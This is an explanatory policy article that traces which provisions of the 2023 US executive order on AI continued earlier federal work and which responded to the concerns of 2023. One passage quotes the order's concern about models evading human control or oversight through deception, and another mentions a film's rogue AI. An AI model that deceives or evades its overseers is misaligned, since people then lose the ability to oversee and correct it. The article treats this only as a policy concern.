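# Which parts of the 2023 US executive order on AI predated the alarm of that year, and which came from it

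## What the order contained and why its origins are disputed

Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), was the most comprehensive set of instructions on AI that a US president had issued. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gave work to more than fifty federal bodies, on subjects as varied as biological weapons, tenant screening and visas for engineers. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

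Commentators have never agreed on where the 2023 executive order on AI came from. Some see it as the latest step in years of federal work on trustworthy AI and civil rights. Others see it as a reaction to ChatGPT and to warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Parts of the order support each view, so its origins have to be traced provision by provision.

### What an executive order can do

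An executive order is a written directive from the president. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can generally revoke it.

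Section 13 limited the order further. Agencies had to act within existing law and the funding Congress provided, and nobody could sue the government to enforce the order. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of "agency", so Biden only "encouraged" them to act.

According to Richards, an executive order usually starts as a draft by an agency or White House official, which the budget office then sends to other interested agencies. They comment, commonly through at least three rounds, before Justice Department lawyers check the result. If this order was drafted in the usual way, many offices had a chance to add their own unfinished business, so the whole text is unlikely to have a single cause.

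Most of the order concerned the government's own work. Two days after the signing, Henshall (2023) pointed out in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that much of it directed agencies to carry out studies or write guidance. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), in *By the Numbers* (2023), counted 150, including open-ended tasks.

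Only a small part of the order applied directly to private companies. Developers of the largest models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report to the government, which also planned rules for cloud providers about their foreign customers. Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

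### Some terms and some offices

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that developers train once on very broad data and then use or adapt for many tasks. Training mostly works by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict missing pieces of its data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The model stores what it learns in numbers called parameters, or weights, and can have many billions of them.

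Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order's interim threshold for company reports was 10²⁶ operations, or 100 million billion billion. Henshall cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that training GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had taken about a fifth of that.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The order's definition covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behaviour and misuse, so it includes testing for both racial bias and help with weapons. The term alone therefore doesn't show which worry led to a given provision.

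The Commerce Department led 24 of the order's tasks by Stanford HAI's count. Some of the most technical went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, led another 12 and can issue instructions that other agencies must follow. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, in 2022.

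### Section by section

The order's first three sections set out its purpose, eight guiding principles and definitions. Sections 4 to 11 assign the tasks. The task counts below for each section come from Harris and Jaikaran, who listed only tasks with explicit deliverables.

Section 4, on safety and security, is the longest, with 27 tasks. NIST had to write guidelines for secure AI development and for red-teaming, and the Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The section also covers the company reports, a study of AI and biological weapons, a screening framework for firms that sell synthetic DNA, and a report on ways to label AI-generated content. Commerce also had to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download.

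Section 5 covers innovation and competition (21 tasks). It includes easier visas for AI specialists, a pilot of a shared national computing resource for researchers, patent guidance on inventions made with AI's help, and support for small businesses and chip start-ups.

Section 6, on workers, sets only four tasks: a report on AI's effects on the labour market, a report on help for displaced workers, a set of principles for employers, and guidance for employers on pay.

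Section 7, on civil rights, contained nine tasks. The Justice Department had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. Other departments had to write guidance on algorithms in public benefits, hiring by federal contractors and tenant screening.

Section 8 contains nine tasks concerning consumers, patients, passengers and students. The health department, for instance, had to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI.

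Section 9 contained six tasks on privacy. OMB had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to publish facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member.

Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, has 29 tasks. OMB had to issue rules requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights or safety. Biden discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and started a hiring drive for technical staff.

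Section 11 (six tasks) covered work abroad, chiefly on common standards and an international framework for managing AI's risks. Section 12 set up a White House council to coordinate the order's implementation.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2025

- February 2019: Trump signed the first executive order on AI, which aimed to maintain US leadership in the field.
- 3 December 2020: Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in federal agencies.
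- December 2020: Congress passed the AI in Government Act.
- 19 January 2021: Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud providers.
- 25 May 2022: Biden signed Executive Order 14074, on policing and criminal justice.
- October 2022: OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which covers agencies' lists of their AI uses.
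- January 2023: NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress had told it to write.
- 16 February 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14091, on racial equity.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 29 January 2024: The White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).
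- 28 March 2024: OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, its rules for agencies' use of AI.
- 30 October 2024: Officials reported more than one hundred completed actions in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the order, and Stanford HAI closed its tracker.

### The case for continuity

Two junior staff members at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) gave the bluntest version of the continuity account, calling the order "a continuation of existing government initiatives" more than an advance in US law. Their reading of the text was not careful. They also reported that the order prohibited using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, but it contains only studies and screening measures on that subject.

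Better-placed readers made the milder claim that the order built on earlier work. Analysts at Brookings wrote that the order and OMB's accompanying memo built "substantively" on the Blueprint and the NIST framework, and Harris and Jaikaran named the same two documents as prior work. Alondra Nelson, who had played a leading role in the Blueprint, welcomed the order through the Center for American Progress, a think tank that had called since April 2023 for a policy that included the Blueprint's framework. Her role gave her a stake in that reading, but also firsthand knowledge of the earlier work.

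The clearest support in the text is section 2(d), the principle on equity and civil rights (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). In it, Biden promised to "build on the important steps that have already been taken" and named the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the racial equity order of February 2023. He was concerned with discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare", which people were documenting long before ChatGPT's release. Two of the three documents appeared after that release, but NIST was already preparing its framework by then, and the equity order's title begins with the word "Further", which suggests that it continued earlier work.

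Other lists of the order's predecessors include the voluntary commitments that companies made in July 2023. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) puts them beside the Blueprint and the framework, and Scientific American and the digital rights group Access Now also counted them among the order's forerunners. A provision that grew out of the commitments built on earlier work, but that work was only three months old and came from the year whose influence is in dispute.

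### The case for a response to 2023

The rival account begins with Biden's state of mind. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden had told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the reporters that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

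According to Reed, Biden had been alarmed largely by fake images and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed also recalled watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with him in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Phone scams with cloned voices are a serious problem but far from a catastrophe. People who say that the order "came from ChatGPT" often conflate concern about such scams with concern about catastrophe, though the two call for different evidence.

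For the fear of catastrophe, the passage to read is section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model". The first half is technical: a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The second half is about danger. The model must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Federal Register text gives three examples of how a model might do so:

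- by substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets;
- by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A developer cannot escape the definition by adding safeguards for users. Governments have worried about weapons and hacking for decades, but the third example, software that deceives its overseers, had mostly concerned researchers on advanced AI. Nothing in the Blueprint or the equity orders leads naturally to it.

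Stanford HAI grouped 23 of the order's requirements under safety standards, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons risks. Its researchers linked them to rising concern in recent policy debates about longer-term national security risks, especially bioweapons. A more hostile account of the order's origins appeared in September 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND. The letter alleges that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson replied that the institute had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. Even if the allegation is right, it mainly concerns one of the order's eight sections.

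Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said in Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* that the administration had to address safety and security, civil rights, and protections for workers and consumers together. He also thought the safety standards and company reports were probably among the order's most significant actions. Boak and O'Brien reported that civil rights and labour groups were pressing the White House to deal with harms already happening. Fortune (2025) later described two camps that often disagreed on priorities and tone but shared a belief in guardrails.

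The order's deadlines don't settle which parts came from the alarm of 2023. Stanford HAI found fixed deadlines for 90 percent of the requirements in section 4, which covers safety, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. That pattern is consistent with the White House treating safety as urgent. But the researchers suggested that short deadlines across the order might mean agencies had already started the work, or that officials wanted results before a new president could revoke the order.

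## How to test where a provision came from

Anyone sorting the order's provisions by origin has to make some choices before looking at any evidence. Deciding what counts as one provision can by itself skew the result.

### What to count

The obvious unit to test is the single requirement, though deciding where one requirement ends and the next begins takes judgment. Stanford HAI's tracker divides the order into 150 requirements, each in its own row with its deadline, responsible agency and related laws or programmes. The planned rules on foreign customers who train large models in American data centres run to several hundred words but take up one row, while three short instructions to the State Department, each only to "consider" a change in visa policy, take up three.

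The count also depends on whether open-ended tasks are included. Harris and Jaikaran left them out and counted more tasks in section 4, on safety, than in section 5, on innovation, whereas the Stanford tracker has 30 rows for section 4 and 36 for section 5.

The tracker's figures for four groups of provisions show how little the number of rows reveals about legal force:

| Group of provisions | Requirements | Share of 150 | Effect on private companies |
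|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring technical staff for government (section 10) | 21 | 14% | None directly |
| Visa directives (section 5.1) | 11 | 7% | None directly |
| Reports on large models and computing clusters (section 4.2) | 3 | 2% | Compulsory |
| Pilot of the National AI Research Resource (section 5.2) | 2 | 1% | Voluntary contributions |

Counting by requirement favours the continuity account, because the order contains many small instructions on long-standing subjects such as federal hiring. Counting by section gives safety and foreign affairs equal weight, one-eighth each, and ignores the variety within each section. Section 4, for example, covers both biological weapons and labels for AI-generated pictures. Counting by legal force favours the other account, because the reporting requirements for developers are among the few provisions that bind private companies and among the most likely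 to have come from the alarm of 2023.

Stanford HAI's researchers warned that raw counts of requirements don't give the full picture, because the requirements vary so much in scale and complexity. A better unit to test is a single instruction to a named official. Instructions that serve the same policy can share one verdict on their origin, but an instruction that combines an old duty with a new one needs a verdict for each. Legal force is worth recording too, but it doesn't help to date a provision.

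### Where to draw the line

The natural cut-off is 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some researchers had worried about advanced AI for years, but the surge in public and official attention came after the release. A later cut-off, such as the AI companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, would wrongly count some early responses to the surge as earlier policy.

Some work began before ChatGPT's release but was published after it. NIST's risk framework, for example, came out two months after ChatGPT but was nearly finished when ChatGPT was released, so going by the publication date would wrongly attribute the framework to ChatGPT's release.

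A sensible test is to compare the provision with the latest version that existed on 30 November 2022, whether that was a statute, a published draft, a funded programme or a formal notice. Only what officials added after that date is new, even if the title stayed the same. If nobody can find an earlier version, it is uncertain when the provision began and whether it predated the alarm.

### Five questions for each provision

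1. Did a law already require it? If so, agencies would have had to do the work with or without ChatGPT. A law that merely permits the work is much weaker evidence, because a president needs legal authority for almost any order and can usually find it in an old statute.

2. Does the text cite an earlier order or programme? The wording around the citation matters. An instruction to "continue" a process points to work in progress, while a borrowed definition points to very little.

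3. Was a draft or process under way before 30 November 2022? Agencies leave a trail of notices, interim reports and budget requests, so this is often the easiest question to settle from public records.

4. What do the drafters say? They know things that the documents don't show, but they usually speak after the event and may want the order to look bolder, or more orderly, than it was. A remark about one provision is worth more than a remark about the whole order.

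5. What did the order add to the older version? The addition might be a new duty, a wider group of people or a newly named danger. Sometimes it is only a date.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Some answers to these questions are stronger evidence than others. Political scientists judge their strength using process tracing, the close study of evidence from a single case to test competing explanations of it. Collier (2011) describes four kinds of test in *Understanding Process Tracing*.

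Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a claim, but passing one doesn't prove it. Finding a "smoking gun" comes close to proving a claim, but not finding one does little to weaken it, because most true claims don't leave such strong evidence. A "straw in the wind" is a clue that slightly changes the odds. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others, which a single piece of evidence rarely does.

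Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse's trainer. A man named Simpson had a possible murder weapon. The killer would have needed one, so Simpson passes that hoop, though plenty of innocent people would pass it too. Then Holmes reasons that whoever drugged the stable boy must have belonged to the trainer's household, because only someone there could have served curry to hide the taste of the opium. Simpson fails that hoop and drops out. (The horse did it.)

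A provision can only have been inherited if an earlier federal version existed. The claim that fear of catastrophe produced it fails if there was a close earlier equivalent. A drafting paper from 2023 that proposed the measure as a response to a catastrophic danger would be strong evidence for that second claim.

In an addendum of 2019, Collier recommended newer work that replaces these all-or-nothing categories with probabilities. The underlying formula is Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability of a claim before the search for a piece of evidence, *a* the chance of finding that evidence if the claim is true, and *b* the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Once the evidence turns up, the probability of the claim becomes

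*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between the tests. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50 percent likely that fear of catastrophe produced a provision. If it did, the chance that a drafting paper giving this reason would surface might be 30 percent, since most such papers stay private. If it did not, the chance might be 3 percent. Finding such a paper would raise the analyst's estimate to 91 percent, but failing to find one would lower it only to 42 percent.

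Now suppose the claim is that the provision was inherited, again with a starting probability of 50 percent. An earlier version might turn up 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false, because agencies had already produced something on most AI subjects. Finding one raises the probability to only 70 percent, but a thorough search that finds nothing cuts it to 8 percent. Nobody can measure these chances for a White House document, but the arithmetic shows why a missing predecessor counts against a claim much more than a missing memo does.

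The addendum also warns that rival explanations can both be true. An old programme and a new fear can both shape the same provision, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

### Solutions waiting for a problem

Such mixtures are common in politics, and the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking consists of three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and people can join the streams and get an issue onto the agenda.

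Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their phrase "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Attention can shift within weeks, but specialists may need years to make an idea technically workable and politically acceptable, so people with a finished proposal have a great advantage when a window opens.

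If the order came about this way, ChatGPT and the worry that followed gave officials a chance to adopt plans they already had, some of which would have little to do with that worry. Tracing a provision's origin then means asking both where its content came from and why it became presidential policy in October 2023. The content may date from 2020 even if the provision became policy because of ChatGPT.

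The model is too flexible to prove much on its own, because almost any successful policy looks in hindsight like an existing solution adopted at the right time. It is a good reason to search for an old draft of a provision, but showing that the provision predated the alarm still requires finding one.

### The four verdicts

The verdicts describe where a provision's content came from:

- Inherited: the provision repeats or carries on work that a law required, or that officials had under way, before the cut-off. A new deadline doesn't change this.
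- Extended: the provision takes an older policy and adds a duty or purpose that the concerns of 2023 explain. This verdict needs evidence for both the old policy and the reason for the addition.
- Frontier-driven: the provision has no close earlier US equivalent, and evidence connects it to fear in 2023 of severe harm from the most capable models. Novelty isn't enough without that connection.
- Product-driven: the spread of generative AI products prompted the provision. Typical concerns are fake images, cloned voices and office workers pasting documents into chatbots.

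Each verdict also needs a judgement of how strong the evidence is. Some provisions will fit none of the four labels well. For example, a measure might be new but come from an ordinary wish to compete with other countries rather than a reaction to danger.

### A full example: the research-resource pilot

The National AI Research Resource is a plan to give researchers shared access to computing power, data and AI models. Under section 5.2, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, had 90 days to launch a pilot.

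The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force and required it to plan the resource, but did not require the pilot. The task force published an interim report in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and its final report in January 2023. The basic design therefore counts as old under the rule for work that straddles the cut-off.

In unusually direct wording, Biden told NSF to launch a pilot that put the resource into practice and followed what the task force had already recommended (Federal Register text). He was telling an agency to start carrying out somebody else's plan. NSF's launch announcement, which Stanford HAI quotes in its tracker, likewise presented the pilot as a first step towards a shared research infrastructure.

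The order added a deadline and a way to get started. Agencies that NSF chose had 45 days to report which of their computers, datasets and other resources the pilot could use, and NSF had to identify suitable private resources. NSF opened the pilot on 24 January 2024, 86 days after the order, with 11 federal partners and more than 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. In May, NSF and the Energy Department announced the first 35 research projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Energy Department's. Assembling that many partners in under three months would have been much harder without an existing plan.

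One phrase in the stated purpose of this part of section 5.2, "risk-mitigation methods for AI", points towards the concerns of 2023. It appears alongside innovation and commercialisation, and is only weak straw-in-the-wind evidence because the task force's plan already accounts for the pilot. The claims that fear of catastrophe or the spread of chatbots produced the pilot both fail the hoop test, because a close federal predecessor existed.

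Strong evidence indicates that the provision predated the alarm of 2023, but the alarm's effect on its timing is less certain. Kingdon's model suggests that the alarm helped to get an existing plan started. That is plausible, but neither the order's text nor the launch shows when NSF would have acted without it.

### A harder example: the visa directives

Section 5.1, on attracting AI specialists from abroad, sets 11 requirements for the State, Homeland Security and Labor departments. These need to be tested separately because the section contains no single project like the pilot.

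Much of the section deals with maintaining existing rules. The State Department had to consider updating a 2009 skills list that helps determine which exchange visitors must spend two years back home before they can get certain other visas. It also had to consider letting some foreign workers renew their visas without leaving the country, under an existing regulation. The Labor Department had 45 days to ask the public about Schedule A, a list of occupations for which employers can skip one step in sponsoring a permanent worker. Existing law permitted all of this work but did not require the departments to do it in 2023.

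The best single clue concerns the H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. The order told Homeland Security to "continue its rulemaking process to modernize the H-1B program". The word "continue" is strong evidence (a "smoking gun") that this work began before the order. It is only weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") that the work began before ChatGPT's release, because the department could have started in the eleven months between the release and the order. Collier likewise notes that how much a surgical knife proves in "Silver Blaze" depends on what else the investigator knows.

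Quick results are also weak evidence that a provision predated the order. Homeland Security announced a final H-1B rule on 30 January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before they finish one, so the department had probably started earlier. The State Department announced its visa renewals on 21 December 2023 as a "Pilot Program To Resume Renewal", which means it had offered such renewals before.

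Section 5.1 repeatedly describes the people Biden wanted to attract as experts in "AI and other critical and emerging technologies". Section 3 defines that phrase as the technologies on a government list updated in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. Officials had therefore singled out these technologies before the surge, which weakens the case that section 5.1 began with it.

Two requirements have no obvious predecessor in the text: a State Department programme to find and recruit talent overseas, and a multilingual guide for AI experts on the government's AI.gov website. Neither deals with a danger or a consumer product. The verdict "extended" fits them best, though the evidence is weak. Both apply an old aim, attracting skilled immigrants, to a field that had become a presidential priority, but no drafter's account or other document connects either to the worries of 2023.

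By mid-2024 Stanford HAI's researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out four of the 11 requirements, including the H-1B rule and the renewal pilot. They rated two as in progress and found no independent evidence for the other five, which included the overseas recruitment programme and both tasks on the 2009 skills list. Because the skills list was also an old project, the results don't fit a simple pattern in which old projects moved quickly and new ones stalled.

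There is moderate evidence that most of this section of the order predated the alarm of 2023. Finding a Homeland Security notice from before December 2022 that proposed the H-1B changes would make the evidence for that requirement strong.

### Three easy mistakes

One mistake is to assume that a provision came from the law listed beside it. Stanford HAI's tracker has a column for related laws and initiatives, which lists the Defense Production Act of 1950 beside the compulsory reports from AI developers. Anyone who read that column as a record of origins would trace rules for frontier models back to 1950. The column also contains errors. For example, it puts the 2009 skills list beside visa renewals, but that list belongs to a different programme. The order itself cites the correct regulation.

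Presidents reuse definitions even more freely. Biden took his definition of AI from the 2020 Act that created the research-resource task force. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, reproduced in the notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, refers to the same definition. Both presidents used it because Congress had already written it, although their aims were opposed. Trump used his order to tell officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

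A provision counts as inherited only if somebody in government acted on the idea before the cut-off, through a law, an order, a budget or at least a formal proposal. A shared computing resource for AI researchers met that standard once Congress had set up a task force to plan it. Films and novels about machines that escape human control are decades older than ChatGPT, and so is some of the research on the problem, but that history alone doesn't make a reporting duty on the subject inherited.

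The last error is to mistake a faster deadline for a new measure. Stanford HAI found that 72 percent of the order's requirements had a completion date, and nearly a fifth of those dates fell within 90 days. Some of these deadlines may have been a reaction to an emergency, but there was also a more ordinary reason to set them. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes a December 2022 review, which found that agencies had been weak and inconsistent in carrying out the AI in Government Act and Trump's two AI orders. The researchers also found that agencies had verifiably completed a considerably higher share of the tasks with deadlines than of those without. An official who wanted neglected work finished would have had good reason to set a deadline even if ChatGPT had never been released.

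## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Section 10.1 of the order covers federal agencies' own use of AI, from software that sorts scientific data to cameras that match faces at airports. Subsections (a) to (e) are the order's strongest example of policy that predated the alarm of 2023. In them, Biden cited a Trump order and a 2022 law by section number, and the main document he requested was one that OMB had owed Congress since 2021.

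### Trump's order of December 2020

Trump's Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), set nine principles for agencies using AI outside defence and national security. Among other things, the AI had to be accurate, secure and understandable to experts, and its benefits had to "significantly outweigh the risks".

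Each agency had 30 days to name an official to coordinate this work. Every year it had to list its current and planned uses of AI, leaving out classified and sensitive ones, and publish as much of the list as it could. If a system broke the principles, the agency had 120 days after finishing its list to plan how to fix or retire it. OMB had 180 days, until 1 June 2021, to publish a roadmap of the guidance it meant to write.

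Much of this appears again in Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Subsection (b) gives each agency's new chief AI officer the duties of Trump's responsible official, citing section 8(c) of the 2020 order. In subsection (e), Biden told OMB to issue yearly instructions for the lists of AI uses and to "update or replace" the guidance that resulted from Trump's order.

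The roadmap has a stranger history. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2023) that OMB finally publish one. OMB refused, on the grounds that the deadlines in Biden's order "effectively provide a public roadmap". The president's own budget office was counting the 2023 order as the completion of a task that Trump had set almost three years earlier. (GAO was in two minds. It marked the roadmap as done in a table and still kept the recommendation.)

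### A memo due in September 2021

The most important predecessor is section 104 of the *AI in Government Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), which Biden did not cite in these subsections. It gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on buying and using AI. The memorandum had to set out the responsibilities of the officials in charge, recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI, identify best practices against discrimination, and supply a template for agencies' plans. Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

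This duty, with its 270-day deadline, was already in the bill text that the Congressional Record (2020) printed on 14 September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

According to GAO, a public draft was due on 25 June 2021 and the final memo on 23 September 2021. OMB released the draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, and the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. The draft was more than two years late and the final memo about two and a half. The final memo was already 14 months overdue when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

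Subsection (b) closely matches the Act. Biden asked OMB to define the role of the officials in charge, recommend ways to reduce barriers, address discrimination and require public reports on compliance. In its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (OMB, 2024), OMB called the 2020 Act "the statute directing OMB to issue this guidance". One commenter had complained that the memo's definition of AI was inconsistent with the one in Biden's order, but OMB kept the Act's definition so that the memo would match the law that required it.

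A shared definition is usually poor evidence of origin, but here the drafters explained why they preferred the older definition. The evidence that the core of subsection (b) was inherited is as strong as it is for any part of the order.

### The law of December 2022

The Advancing American AI Act is harder to place. It became law on 23 December 2022, 23 days after ChatGPT's release and so just inside the surge. But its text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, looks older. For the overdue memo, Congress told OMB to consider Trump's nine principles, recommended practices that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had updated in April 2021, and the views of other agencies, industry, academics and civil rights experts. Three weeks would also have been very little time to draft and pass such a law.

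Section 7225 of the Act required agencies by law to keep producing the lists of AI uses that Trump had ordered. The requirement lasted five years, and no later president could cancel it alone. Biden cited the section in subsection (e), so the lists were clearly inherited from earlier policy. He added an instruction to expand, where appropriate, agencies' reporting on how they managed the risks of each use.

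Section 7224(d), on procurement, gave OMB a year to find an initial way to ensure that AI contracts followed the guidance due under the 2020 Act and protected privacy, civil rights and government data. Biden repeated that task in subsection (d)(ii), again with a citation, but gave OMB until 180 days after the memo came out. The memo was due within 150 days, so the work could run until 24 September 2024, nine months past Congress's deadline. OMB (2024) issued memorandum M-24-18, on buying AI, on that day.

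| Task for OMB | Earlier deadline | Deadline under Biden's order | Date done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap of planned guidance | 1 June 2021 | None | 30 October 2023, by OMB's reckoning |
| Draft memo on agencies' use of AI | 25 June 2021 | None | 1 November 2023 |
| Final memo | 23 September 2021 | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 |
| Means of aligning AI contracts with the memo | 23 December 2023 | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2024 |

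Biden's timetable for procurement was slower than the law's because contracts could not follow guidance that did not yet exist. The procurement task is also inherited, though the evidence is a little weaker than for the inventories because the only law that spells it out came after the cut-off.

### How well the older rules had worked

Agencies were already using AI, and planning more uses, before the order. GAO examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty of them reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses, and three reported none. NASA reported the most, with 390, and the Education Department reported one. Only 228 of the uses were definitely in operation. Agencies described 516 as planned and gave no stage of development for 346.

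Nine agencies had included 277 research projects that they should have left out, more than a fifth of the list of AI uses. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Only five of the 20 agencies had supplied full information for every use.

These errors make the 2022 total a poor baseline for judging M-24-10. A later list could shrink because agencies filtered out research, or grow because they searched harder, even if their use of AI stayed the same. From 2024, the memo also required agencies to mark which uses affected people's rights or safety, describe the risks and explain how they were managing them. The guidance under Trump's order had required little more than a name, a summary, a contact and a stage of development for each use.

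Agencies had made less progress on fixing or retiring systems that broke Trump's principles. Of the 20 agencies with uses to report, ten had written the required plan, two had partly done so and eight had not. Two agencies without plans, the Commerce and Interior Departments, said they had checked their systems and found that all of them were already consistent with the principles.

### What Biden added

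Subsections (a) to (e) contain several things that neither Trump nor Congress had required, of which the chief AI officer is the best known. All 23 agencies in GAO's audit already had at least one "responsible AI official". Most of the 29 officials had another main job, such as chief technology officer or chief data officer. OMB told GAO that the new post "subsumes" the old one.

The new officers had more authority. M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (OMB, 2024), required large agencies to appoint someone of senior executive rank, who would advise the agency's head and could exempt a system from the memo's safeguards. An agency could still give the job to its chief information officer or a similar official if that person had significant expertise in AI.

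Large agencies also had to set up a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with members from offices such as civil rights, budget, privacy and law. The board had to meet at least twice a year. This too was a modest change. Trump had told his responsible officials to work with each agency's existing data governance body, and OMB let agencies use an existing body as their board if it had the right members. Subsection (a) created a council of agencies chaired by OMB, whereas Trump had asked agencies to join interagency groups from a recommended list. Subsection (c), on measuring agencies' progress with AI, has no obvious single predecessor, although Biden told OMB to draw on "existing related efforts".

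These changes could have happened without ChatGPT. Officials who had watched agencies neglect the 2020 rules had good reason to want a more senior person in charge and a board that had to meet. "Extended" is therefore the best verdict for the officers and boards. There is strong evidence for the older policy, but only weak evidence that the worries of 2023 explain the additions.

The compulsory safeguards are a bigger change. Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, including some that he said came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. Agencies had to consult the public, check the quality of data, look for discrimination, tell people about the use of AI, monitor it, and offer human review of adverse decisions. Officials had published or largely written all of that material before ChatGPT's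 release, but the requirement that federal agencies follow it was new in 2023.

The harshest penalty, switching a system off, had a precedent in Trump's rule that agencies should fix or retire systems that didn't comply. But Trump had asked agencies only to "strive" to carry out their plans within 180 days, with whatever resources they had. Biden's OMB gave them a list of specific checks and a fixed deadline.

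The influence of 2023 is easier to see in a list further down in subsection (b). It covers red-teaming for generative AI, labels on its output, and safeguards against sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people, all of which respond to new products. Biden asked for recommendations on these subjects, while the rules on rights and safety were requirements.

### M-24-10 at the airport

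The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses facial recognition to check passengers' identities at airport checkpoints. Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) cites the right to opt out of these scans as an example of the memo's new safeguards.

An agency first had to decide whether a system counted as affecting rights or safety, which depended on whether its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action. OMB also listed purposes that it presumed would count, including decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal. The list had 28 purposes, according to *The White House*, by the Center for American Progress. A chief AI officer could overrule that presumption for a particular system, but only with a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB.

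For a system that affected rights, as face matching at a checkpoint plausibly does, OMB required the following:

- The agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit (shorter waits, say), its risks and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use it.
- It had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use, and people who had not helped to develop it had to review the results.
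- It had to compare the system's accuracy across demographic groups and reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.
- It had to consult the people affected, including on how any opt-out would work.
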